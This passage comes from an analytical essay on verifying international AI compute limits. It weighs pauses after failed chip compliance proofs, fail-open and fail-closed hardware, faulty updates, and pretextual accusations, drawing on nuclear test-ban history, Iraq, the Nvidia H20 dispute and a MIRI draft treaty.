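The calculation changes if the Verifier will soon know more. Suppose the harm at stake over the three days is 200, enough to justify a three-day pause at 2 percent. Suppose also that the results of a second test will arrive tomorrow and that, as in the earlier example, the test confirms 90 percent of violations and clears 95 percent of innocent Provers.

The Verifier now has to decide only whether to pause today. A one-day pause costs 1, so it is justified if a violation would do more than 49 of harm before tomorrow. If the test then confirms the failure, the probability of a violation rises to about 27 percent, and a harm of only about 5 justifies two more days of pause. If the test clears the Prover, the probability falls to 0.2 percent, and the harm would have to exceed 930 to justify continuing the pause.

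| Choice | Net benefit if 10 of the 200 occurs today | Net benefit if 67 of the 200 occurs today |
|---|---|---|
| Pause for all three days | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Pause today, continue only if the test confirms | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| Keep running today, pause only if the test confirms | 3.3 | 2.3 |

Committing to three days is the worst choice in both columns. Whether to pause today depends on how much harm could occur before the test result arrives, which depends on the number of chips and the stage of the run. If a pause tomorrow could still prevent the eventual violation, its severity has no bearing on whether to pause today.

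A Prover could abuse this reasoning by promising new evidence every day. When the Verifier agrees to wait, it should set a deadline and ask for evidence that it can collect itself. If the Prover blocks collection without a good reason, the Verifier should raise its estimate of p.

### Chips that stop and chips that carry on

Designers who automate the response to a failed proof choose that response before anyone knows why the proof failed. A fail-closed chip stops working when its proof fails, while a fail-open chip keeps working and leaves people to decide how to respond.

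O'Gara and colleagues describe a fail-closed design called offline licensing, in which a chip performs operations only if it holds a valid cryptographic license. They suggest it where the risks warrant it or where governments trust the chip's owner less. Such a chip could not complete a long secret run after its license expired, even if its owner cut every outside connection. But a broken license server or an attacker who blocked renewals could stop a lawful data center.

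A fail-open chip keeps running when its compliance proof fails, so an innocent fault barely affects the owner, but a violator can escape scrutiny for a while by making the proof fail on purpose. The design is reasonable only if somebody investigates each failure quickly.

A grace period is a compromise between shutting chips down immediately and letting them keep running. If licenses last 30 days and chips renew them daily, a server outage stops chips only if it lasts more than four weeks. But a violator gets the same four weeks, and 5,000 chips can reach the compute limit in 23 days. For 100,000 chips, the grace period would have to be shorter than 28 hours to prevent this. The largest fleets can therefore have the least protection against a mistaken shutdown, even though it would cost them the most.

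Limiting what a chip can do would be less disruptive than stopping it. O'Gara and colleagues discuss hardware that restricts how many chips can be connected to each other. A chip with an expired license could still work in a small group to serve users, but it would lose its links to the thousands of other chips that a large training run needs. This would protect the hospital in the earlier example, although an honest developer's training run would still stop.

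### When a false alarm destroys something

Some anti-tamper designs go further and erase data or disable the hardware. The US standard for cryptographic devices, FIPS 140, already requires devices at its higher security levels to erase their secret keys when somebody opens the cover. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), Petrie, Aarne and colleagues propose enclosing AI chips together with a processor that enforces agreed rules, with protection that could erase secrets or disable the device if somebody tampers with it.

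A good reason to make this response automatic is that no committee could meet in time to stop an attacker who has opened the chip. The attacker may need only moments to read the key, and could then forge proofs for as long as the Verifier trusts that key.

But a sensor can also respond to a technician's mistake, a dead battery or an unusual temperature. At an assumed price of $30,000, destroying a chip costs about 200 times as much as pausing it for three days. If the probability of tampering is 2 percent, destroying the chip is justified only if stopping actual tampering would prevent more than about $1.5 million in harm. A faulty sensor in one machine might be tolerable, but a faulty update that triggered chip destruction in 100,000 machines would destroy $3 billion of equipment within hours.

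Erasing a key also destroys evidence. The chip can no longer sign a report, so the Verifier may never learn whether somebody attacked the chip. If the device also deletes the only copy of a model's weights, the company loses months of work and the means to prove what it was doing.

Designers can protect the key without destroying everything else. The chip could erase its key, lock itself and keep a sealed record of the sensor readings. Representatives of both sides would examine the chip and issue a new key if the cause was innocent. The loss would then be repairable instead of permanent, though repairs would be slow if thousands of chips locked at once.

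### One faulty update, seen from two capitals

Faulty updates sometimes disable machines around the world within hours. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike distributed an update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike withdrew it after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the machines by hand.

Imagine that Country A has 500,000 declared AI chips, which Country B monitors under a treaty. One night the chips' manufacturer, which is in Country B, releases an update with a bug in the code that signs attestation reports. By morning, none of the chips can produce a proof.

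| Design | What Country A sees | What Country B sees |
|---|---|---|
| Fail-open | Its chips work normally, and then Country B asks why they are silent | Half a million chips are silent and may be training a prohibited model |
| Fail-closed | Half a million chips stop after an update from Country B | Half a million chips are silent, and it has to trust that they have stopped |

If the chips fail open, officials in Country B will be the most alarmed. They know that 500,000 chips could pass the limit before the end of the day, and anyone who treats the failures as independent will be almost certain of a violation. Baker and colleagues note that in nuclear non-proliferation, refusing to cooperate could be presumed to indicate a substantive violation. If Country B applied that presumption here without first establishing that the silence was a refusal, it would be making an accusation on the basis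 of a signing bug.

If the chips fail closed, Country A is the most alarmed. Its companies and government offices have lost computing they depend on, and the cause came from a rival's territory. Country A would naturally disconnect the data centers from the outside as a precaution, but this would also cut off the monitoring that could reassure Country B. Each government would then have seen the other do something that looks like preparing for a conflict.

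*Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a collection from Tsinghua University in Beijing, describes this danger in general terms. Xiao writes that governments may increasingly see system failures as signs of hostile intent, and that the ambiguity itself could be destabilizing in a crisis.

A rough estimate of the odds would help both sides. Suppose a faulty update silences a whole country's chips once in 20 years, and a government attempts a sudden violation with its whole fleet once in 1,000 years. Then, when every chip goes silent, the probability of a violation is about 2 percent. An update went out the same night, which makes a bug even more likely, but a government planning a violation might choose that night as cover.

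At $2 an hour, pausing 500,000 chips costs $24 million a day. The pause rule justifies a one-day pause if a violation would do more than about $1.2 billion of harm that day. A government that fears a decisive military disadvantage could easily put the harm higher, so Country B would have a reasonable case for asking Country A to stop its chips for a day. The same rule does not justify attacking the data centers, because an attack on an innocent country could start a war, which would make C far larger than $24 million.

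The two governments could also prevent most of the problem. If the manufacturer sent each update to 1 percent of the chips first, a bug would stop only 5,000 chips from reporting, and those chips would need 23 days to reach the limit. Country B could install the update on its own test machine and see the same failure. Power meters and network taps that do not use the chips' signing software would keep reporting, and could show whether the fleet's activity had changed overnight.

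### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Some strategists think governments will threaten force whether or not they have a treaty. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, in which the expectation of sabotage by rivals is supposed to stop a state from making an aggressive bid for AI dominance. Rivals would begin with covert cyberattacks and, if those failed, might escalate to physical attacks on data centers. The paper argues that the major powers are already in a similar situation, since large AI projects are easy to disrupt and hard to hide.

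Critics have focused on the trigger. Abecassis (2025), in *Refining MAIM*, argues that deterrence needs clear thresholds that the other side can recognize, set early enough to leave time for a response. Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, argues that states may misjudge a rival's progress, and so could miss a real bid for dominance or attack a project that was not one.

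One advantage of a vague threshold is that a government unsure where the line is may stay well away from it. This works only for things the government controls, such as the size of the models it trains. It can't prevent every bit flip or software bug, so if a failed proof could trigger sabotage, a country that complied carefully could still be sabotaged.

Covert sabotage would also make failed proofs harder to interpret. Operators normally treat the frequent failures in a large cluster as faults, but if they knew a rival was secretly damaging chips, they would have to consider whether each unusual failure was an attack. O'Gara and colleagues warn of a related problem, in which organizations that suspect their competitors of breaking the rules race to avoid falling behind.

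Hendrycks and his co-authors recognize some of these risks. They recommend that states clarify escalation steps, build data centers away from cities, and improve transparency through inspections. Reliable compliance proofs would help, since a long record of valid proofs gives a rival less reason to attack. The governments would still need to agree that a failed proof justifies questions and, at most, a short pause, and that it never justifies sabotage by itself.

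### The 46-cent chip

The United States faced a similarly ambiguous warning early on June 3, 1980, and did not launch an attack. Displays at the headquarters of its nuclear bomber force showed two submarine-launched missiles approaching, and seconds later showed more. Bomber crews ran to their aircraft and started the engines.

The warning came from a defective chip that cost 46 cents. Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater (1980) investigated the incident in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*. The North American air defense command, NORAD, continually sent test messages to confirm that its communication lines worked. These messages had the same format as real warnings, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The faulty chip replaced some of the zeros with twos.

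Several things helped the officers hold back. They could check directly with the satellite and radar operators, whose sensors showed no launch. Displays at different command posts also disagreed, which fit a computer fault better than an attack. The officers had a set sequence of conference calls for assessing a warning, so starting the bombers' engines did not commit them to anything further. And because American missile submarines would have survived a first strike, the country could wait a few minutes and still be able to retaliate.

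Afterwards, NORAD kept the system running in the same configuration to see whether the error would return. It did on June 6, and engineers traced it to the chip. NORAD later added a check to the messages so that the receiving computers could detect such errors.

The most useful precedent for AI oversight is NORAD's use of satellites and radars as a second source of evidence. Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification, including network taps, power sensors and whistleblower programs. If the attestation system fails, the others can supply that second source, as long as they do not depend on the same keys or software.

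The comparison fails in several ways. A missile launch is visible from space, whereas a prohibited training run may look like a permitted one. The Americans were also examining their own equipment, but an AI Verifier needs the Prover's cooperation to open a suspect machine. The uncertainty in 1980 could not last long because any missiles would soon have arrived, while a suspicion of secret training can persist for months. A government that expects a rival's AI lead to be permanent might also believe it has no equivalent of the submarines that would have survived a missile attack.

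The longer timescale makes restraint easier in AI oversight. Officers in 1980 had minutes to judge the warning, whereas most violations of a training limit would take days or weeks. The known false alarms are a biased sample for studying restraint, because if one had started a nuclear war, probably nobody would have survived to study it.

### The US-China incident channel

A direct line between governments would let Country A explain its faulty update before Country B draws its own conclusions. The United States and China announced such a channel for AI incidents on September 26, 2026, after a summit in Washington. CBS News reported that they also planned an AI dialogue for November and agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries.

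The emergency channel is meant to keep AI incidents or misunderstandings from growing into national security crises. It was not yet operational in mid-November, although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng had discussed it in September, according to a Reuters report relayed by the US international broadcaster VOA (2026). Reuters' sources said the two sides were relying largely on direct contact between senior officials in the meantime.

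A failed proof would test details of the alert channel that the governments have not published. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that no public statement specifies who would staff the channel, which incidents require notice, or what should happen after an alert. It also cites Christopher LaRoche's warning in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that, without shared criteria, one side could misread a technical event as an attack.

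Trump and Xi did not visibly settle these points when they met in Shenzhen on November 19. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that Xi called for more communication on AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. The Chinese account also included promises of greater cooperation on AI and an action plan for strategic stability, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, which reported no major breakthrough. The White House had not released its own account by the next day, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*.

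The most specific result came from Bessent, who told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. None of these accounts reports that the incident channel had started to operate.

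The United States and China scheduled their next AI dialogue for November 27, according to the Taiwanese news site UDN in *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. By early December, no clear public sign of its outcome had appeared, and relations had grown tenser. On November 30, Washington warned American companies about growing risks in China, and Beijing accused it of "smearing" the country. Trump and Xi were still expected to meet at the G20 summit in Miami later in December, according to WPXI's *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms*.

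For failed compliance proofs, the missing threshold could be an amount of unverified computing. The governments might agree to notify each other when silent chips could have done a tenth of the computing needed to reach the limit (about 11,500 chip-days). The first message would state how many chips were silent, when they went silent, the latest update they received, and what the sender did not yet know. Half a million silent chips would cross that threshold in about 33 minutes, so both ends of the channel would need technical staff on duty at night.

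## Ambiguous failures as pretexts for coercion

An incident channel can help two governments that both want to know why the chips stopped reporting, but it can do little if one of them has already decided to act and only needs a pretext.

A pretext is a stated reason that is not the real reason for an action. Suppose a government orders a company to stop all 5,000 of its chips, citing an unknown firmware hash reported by 40 of them. If officials compared the hashes with the wrong reference list, the order is an honest mistake. If they know a violation is unlikely but stop the chips because they greatly fear one, the order is excessive caution, which time pressure encourages. If their real aim is to delay the company's next model, the unknown hash is a pretext.

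An order issued by mistake, out of excessive caution, or as a pretext looks the same on the first day. If a second test clears the company, officials who had made a mistake would lift the order, overcautious ones would probably lift it late, and those who wanted the delay would find another objection. An official may sincerely believe that the company is cheating and still use the failed check as a pretext, if they would have issued the order without it.

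Nobody can observe what would have happened, so outsiders have to rely on signs:

- The government treats similar failures differently. A friendly company whose chips report the same hash gets a letter instead of a shutdown.
- It refuses a cheap further test, such as reading the firmware directly from a few chips.
- It makes demands unrelated to the fault, for example asking for the model's weights or for a trade concession.
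- It fixed its response before the inquiry, so that the shutdown order is older than the failed check.

Each sign can have an innocent explanation. The friendly company may have a better record, and a sensible government prepares orders in advance. Suppose one in ten coercive responses is a pretext, and governments refuse a cheap test in 60 percent of pretextual cases but only 10 percent of sincere ones. A refusal then raises the probability of a pretext from 10 to 40 percent. These rates are invented, but a single sign clearly justifies asking questions without establishing bad faith.

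### What the mathematics fixes and what people choose

One argument for cryptographic checks is that they limit arbitrary power. Others have to take an inspector's word that a seal looked broken, but anyone with the signed report and the reference list can repeat a hash comparison. A government also cannot forge a chip's signature without the chip's key, so it cannot simply invent a failure.

The inputs mathematically determine the comparison's output, but people choose the inputs and decide what follows from the output.

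| What people choose | How a Verifier could abuse it | What would expose the abuse |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerance | Set it so tight that honest work fails | The tolerance and the honest error rate, published before the check |
| Reference values | Leave a legitimate firmware version off the list | Dated, signed copies of every list |
| Firmware | Have the manufacturer issue an update that breaks the proof | The update's hash and a test on a neutral machine |
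| Meaning of a failure | Call an outage a refusal | Written definitions and earlier decisions |
| Penalty | Punish one Prover and warn another | A public list of failures and responses |

A Verifier could produce a failure without forging anything. In the earlier example of 300 rerun segments, the Verifier rejected 26 percent of honest records. If it tightened the tolerance until honest segments failed one time in 100, it would reject 95 percent of honest records. It could also check a disliked company more often than others. At the 1 percent false-alarm rate used earlier, an honest company checked 250 times will very likely fail at least once, while one checked 10 times has only a 10 percent chance of doing so.

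Repeating a training segment requires the company's data and weights, so only the few people with access to a trusted facility could check the result and contradict a dishonest Verifier.

Defenders of cryptographic checks can reply that published rules and signed records still make abuse easier to expose. If the Verifier had to enter each reference list in a public, append-only log, everyone could see that it had removed a hash the day before a check. That is an advantage over having to argue about what an inspector saw. But a long argument over nuclear tests suggests that exposing an abuse does not stop it.

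### The 150-kiloton limit

In the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. In December 1985 President Reagan reported that the Soviet Union had "likely violated" the treaty, in his *Message to the Congress Transmitting a Report on Soviet Noncompliance* (The American Presidency Project).

American analysts estimated the yield of a Soviet test from the size of its seismic waves, using a formula based largely on explosions in Nevada. Hot rock beneath the Nevada test site absorbs much of a wave's energy, while the cold, solid rock beneath the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan transmits it strongly. A Soviet test therefore looked bigger than an American test of the same yield unless analysts subtracted a correction *b* from the measured magnitude *m*. With the Nevada formula for large explosions in Evernden and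 Marsh (1987), *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*, the yield in kilotons is

yield = 10^(1.25(*m* − *b*) − 4.95)

The largest Soviet tests after 1976 reached a magnitude of about 6.2. The estimated yield of such a test depends heavily on the correction.

| Correction *b* | Estimated yield |
|---|---|
| None | 630 kilotons |
| 0.2, the US government's value from 1977 | 355 kilotons |
| 0.40, the least that the evidence supported, according to Evernden and Marsh | 200 kilotons |
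| 0.45, their own estimate for the Kazakhstan site | 173 kilotons |

Evernden and Marsh say officials chose 0.2 against the evidence and never explained why. Evernden was not a neutral judge, since he had helped discover the problem in the early 1970s, but independent evidence also supported a large correction. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) reports that the Nevada formula gave 300 kilotons for a 1965 test in Alaska whose announced yield was 80 kilotons. It adds that the government classified the exact constants it used, so outsiders could not repeat the official calculation exactly.

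Similar yield estimates had very different consequences for the Soviet Union and the United States. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for Congress, found that about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests had central estimates above the 150-kiloton limit. The same methods put about as many American tests over the limit. All the estimates were within the scatter expected if both countries had complied, and the treaty allowed for one or two slight, accidental breaches a year.

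The United States also delayed an easy way to get evidence. Once both countries ratified the treaty, they were to exchange geological data and the yields of two tests from each distinct testing area, which would have helped to settle the correction. The Senate declined to approve ratification partly because the yields were uncertain, so the exchange did not happen until June 1988. The Office of Technology Assessment reports that many experts doubted the value of yields that nobody could verify. The United States was still willing to investigate, and the Reagan administration proposed measuring large tests on site with a cable that the explosion's shock wave crushes.

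Conservatives saw the opposite political bias. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* argues that the Carter administration introduced the correction in 1977 to avoid confronting Moscow, and that it made apparent violations of around 300 kilotons count as compliant. The Alaskan test is good evidence against this, because it showed the need for a correction 12 years earlier.

The evidence that the yield estimates were too high is strong, but bad faith is harder to show. *Lies that stopped a test ban*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, claims that the accusations were known to be false when first made. But Evernden and Marsh calculate that five large Soviet tests averaged about 175 kilotons even with a correction of 0.45. They attribute this to possible small errors in the method, but an official could honestly have suspected slight breaches.

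The case for a pretext is stronger for the refusal to negotiate a complete test ban. Van der Vink and Paine argue that opponents of a ban exaggerated verification problems because they wanted to keep testing. New verification procedures satisfied the Senate in 1990, but the Bush administration still wanted an undefined period of implementation before it would consider further limits. If verification had been the real obstacle, solving the problem should have changed the policy. This reading remains disputed, and two of its main sources are not independent, because van der Vink also directed the study for Congress.

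### The Kara Sea event

On August 16, 1997, seismic stations recorded a small disturbance near Novaya Zemlya, Russia's Arctic test site. Two days later the CIA told senior officials that Russia had probably conducted a nuclear test. The United States summoned the Russian ambassador and protested in Moscow.

The event had actually occurred about 130 kilometers away, beneath the Kara Sea. *U.S. Officials Acted Hastily In Nuclear Test Accusation* (Smith, 1997) reconstructs the mistake. Within about an hour, a monitoring center in Virginia had placed the event at sea. The CIA's committee then discarded data from two of the stations, which it considered poorly calibrated, and concluded that the event was probably at sea but could have been at the test site. The alert left out this doubt. Someone had also entered the coordinates of an earlier Russian test by mistake.

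The analysts had reasons to be suspicious. Satellite photographs showed workers lowering equipment into the ground at the test site that week, and the event occurred near the hour, as past Russian tests had. Russia said it was conducting experiments without nuclear fission. The Energy Department had done similar work in Nevada that summer, and the administration had turned down a proposal to let international observers watch.

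Officials were slow to correct the record. Arms Control Today's *CIA Says Seismic Event Near Russian Test Site Not a Nuclear Explosion* (1997) notes that the government took more than two months to rule out a nuclear test, although the event's location had long pointed to an earthquake. Even in its November 4 statement, the CIA said experts could not be certain whether the event was an explosion or an earthquake. The Federation of American Scientists described a strong consensus among seismologists in four countries that it was a small earthquake.

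A Russian spokesman suggested that the reports were connected with the Senate's debate on a comprehensive test ban, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Russian Nuclear Test on Novaya Zemlya*. Somebody may have leaked the suspicion to influence that debate. But the government itself was probably not looking for a pretext, and the evidence fits an honest mistake followed by an embarrassed retreat. The Clinton administration supported the test ban, and a false accusation of Russian cheating gave the treaty's opponents an argument. The protest led to no further measures, and the CIA's committee began to back down within weeks.

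### Iraq's missing records

The United States and Britain invaded Iraq in March 2003. The main reason they gave was that Iraq had kept chemical and biological weapons and was reviving its nuclear program. Part of their case rested on missing proof, because Iraq had secretly destroyed most of its banned weapons in 1991 and could not document the destruction. UN inspectors listed large quantities as unaccounted for, but their head, Hans Blix, warned the Security Council in February 2003 against jumping to the conclusion that the weapons existed.

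The intelligence was wrong. After the invasion, an American-led survey found no stockpiles. In 2004 the Senate Intelligence Committee concluded that most of the key judgments in the main US intelligence assessment were overstated or unsupported. It also found no evidence that officials had pressured analysts to change their judgments, which suggests that the errors at that stage were mistakes rather than fabrications.

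The decision to invade shows stronger signs of a pretext. According to a British government memo from July 2002, the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service came back from Washington with the impression that war was seen as inevitable and that "the intelligence and facts were being fixed around the policy." Inspectors did not return to Iraq until four months later. On March 7, 2003, Blix said the key remaining tasks would take months, and the invasion began less than two weeks later. The invading governments thus turned down a further test that would have cost far less than a war. Britain's official inquiry concluded in 2016 that the country had joined the invasion before exhausting the peaceful options.

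Supporters of the war replied that Iraq had obstructed inspectors for years and had readmitted them only because an army was gathering on its border, and that the army could not stay there indefinitely. Many governments that opposed the invasion also suspected that Iraq had weapons. The error about the weapons is therefore established, but how far they explain the decision to invade is still disputed. The timing is hard to reconcile with the claim that they were the whole reason.

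### China's questions about the H20

Nvidia designed the H20 chip for the Chinese market to comply with US export rules. The US government blocked its sale to China in April 2025 and reversed the decision that summer. About two weeks later, on July 31, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over concerns that somebody could track the chips or turn them off remotely, according to CTV News' *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips*. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors that would give anyone remote access or control.

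The regulator's notice, quoted by TRT World (2025), cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips. It also cited unnamed American experts who had supposedly revealed that Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technologies were mature. Quartz's *China questions Nvidia over fears of security risks with its H20 chip* links the notice to the Chip Security Act, which had recently been introduced in Congress. But a bill that would require location tracking in future exports is not evidence that chips already on sale contain a hidden function.

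A pretext is plausible because China wants its companies to buy Chinese chips, and the US commerce secretary had just said that the sales would keep China "addicted" to American technology. However, the regulator only asked Nvidia for an explanation and supporting documents. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) notes that a summons is typically not a penalty under Chinese law. Asking for an explanation is a proportionate response to even a weak suspicion, and a government that depends on a foreign chip has a legitimate interest in knowing whether a foreigner can switch it off.

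The public evidence doesn't establish that Nvidia's H20 chip had a backdoor, or that China's accusation was a pretext. Nvidia could not prove that the chip had no hidden function, just as a company cannot prove that it has done no secret training, so the regulator would have been fairer to name a firmware version and a test it would accept. AI oversight would raise the same suspicion on a larger scale, because a chip that openly reports to a foreign Verifier, or stops on the Verifier's command, has the kind of function that China accused Nvidia of hiding in the H20.

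### Who may stop the chips

One safeguard is to require several parties to approve a shutdown. Engineers could build this into the hardware, so that a chip obeys a stop order only if enough keyholders have signed it. Suppose five keyholders decide independently, and each would sign 10 percent of abusive orders and 80 percent of justified ones.

| Signatures required | Abusive shutdown goes ahead | Justified shutdown goes ahead |
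|---|---|---|
| Any one of five | 41% | Over 99.9% |
| Three of five | 0.9% | 94% |
| All five | 0.001% | 33% |

Critics object that a veto protects violators, and the last row supports this objection. If the accused government holds one of the keys and always refuses to sign, its chips can never be shut down under a unanimity rule. Under the three-of-five rule, a justified shutdown would still go ahead 82 percent of the time. The accused government should have no vote in its own case. A veto is easiest to defend for irreversible measures, and nobody should be able to veto a request for clarification or an inexpensive test.

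The calculation assumes that the keyholders act independently. If three of the five always follow the same powerful ally, that ally can order a shutdown alone. Choosing keyholders with different interests may therefore matter more than increasing their number.

Whether the chip runs or stops by default also matters. If a chip needs signatures from several parties to keep running, as in some licensing schemes, any one of them can stop it by declining to sign. A design that needs their signatures to shut the chip down also requires multilateral approval, but it lets any one party block a shutdown.

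### Making abuse costly

Governments should agree on what counts as a breach, and what the consequences will be, before any check fails. An article in War on the Rocks, a magazine on defense and foreign policy, includes this in its outline of a US-Chinese agreement to declare large training runs. The test-ban dispute shows that the agreement should also specify the method of measurement. The 1974 treaty set an exact limit in kilotons and excused small accidental breaches, but the United States and the Soviet Union had not agreed on how to convert a seismic signal into a yield.

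The same article warns that domestic opponents can use any remaining uncertainty to demand more assurance, and each new demand may expose more secrets. To limit this, it proposes letting the monitored country check what the monitors collected, kept and disclosed, so that a demand unrelated to the fault would at least leave a record. The article concedes that nobody knows whether this would work against a determined state.

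The body that investigates a failure should not also choose the punishment. An investigator who has already announced a penalty has a reason to find a violation. In the Horizon case, the British Post Office was both the accuser and the operator of the computer system, and it wrongly prosecuted hundreds of subpostmasters using the system's faulty data. Separating these roles helps less if the same government appoints both bodies.

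The Verifier should publish its false-alarm rate and list how it responded to each failure. If two companies each had 1,000 failed proofs in a year and the Verifier investigated 5 of one company's and 50 of the other's, it would have to explain the difference. Publishing the false-alarm rate is less risky than publishing the detection rate, which a violator could use to calculate how much it can hide.

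An appeal should suspend any measure that would do permanent damage, such as destroying chips or disclosing a model. It should not automatically lift a short pause, or violators would appeal to gain time. The appeal body would need to rule within days, because a company that wins after six months may already have lost its customers.

A government that wanted to delay a foreign competitor would have less reason to demand a pause if it had to compensate the competitor for the lost computing time. At $2 per chip-hour, a 30-day pause of 100,000 chips would cost $144 million, although a month's lead could be worth more to the government.

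But charging the accusing government for every mistaken pause would also deter reasonable ones, because most pauses ordered on a small chance of serious harm turn out to be unnecessary. A common fund could compensate the company in those cases. The government would pay only if it had refused an available test or continued the pause after a test cleared the company.

### The MIRI draft agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a full draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which expects superintelligent AI to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with current methods. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations. An executive council, with the United States and China as its first members, would govern the agreement by consensus. Each council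 member could veto decisions of the technical body that runs daily verification.

Several articles would restrain a country from making hasty accusations. A country with a concern first notifies the other side, which has 36 hours to acknowledge the message and five days to clarify. The council can then order a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. The host must grant access within 24 hours, and both the host and the country that requested the inspection must approve the inspectors. Each country could face up to 20 challenge inspections a year, far more than the numbers Washington and Moscow disagreed over in 1963.

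Under Article XII, a member state may take "Protective Actions," including cyberattacks and military strikes on AI hardware, if there is "credible evidence" that anyone is working toward superintelligence in breach of the agreement. The actions must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. A state may not use them as a pretext for territorial acquisition, regime change, resource extraction or broader military aims. It must publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop, and the council reviews the action afterwards.

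Treaties rarely address pretexts so openly, and critics could check the public statement. But neither Article XII nor the draft's list of definitions defines credible evidence. Under those definitions, unauthorized development above the limits is also presumed to aim at superintelligence, so an accuser would not have to prove intent. Because the draft's limit is a tenth of the one in the earlier examples, half a million silent chips could exceed it in about half an hour. A government looking for a reason to attack could cite a faulty update as evidence.

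The vetoes are also misplaced, because an inspection needs consensus but a military strike needs no prior approval. The United States or China could therefore block any inspection of its own sites. The later review is weak too, because if the council needs consensus to find that an attack was unjustified, the attacker can veto the finding. Other countries have no veto, and a third state accused by both Washington and Beijing can appeal only to the council they control.

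Scher and colleagues modeled their inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council's members vote to stop it. That rule cannot work in their draft's two-member council, where every decision requires either both members or just one. The draft allows the council to add members, and a larger council could let inspections proceed without the accused country's consent.

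Scher and colleagues acknowledge that no agreement can prevent a state from taking action it considers necessary for its own security. They made Article XII explicit partly to deter violators and limit misuse. The treaty can still influence how other countries respond. Under the draft, members agree not to treat measured Protective Actions as provocative or to retaliate for them. An amended version could reserve this protection for a state that had first requested an inspection and either been refused or found a violation. Vetoing an inspection would then no longer help a country shield itself from Protective Actions. A state that attacked without requesting an inspection would face the usual consequences of starting a war.
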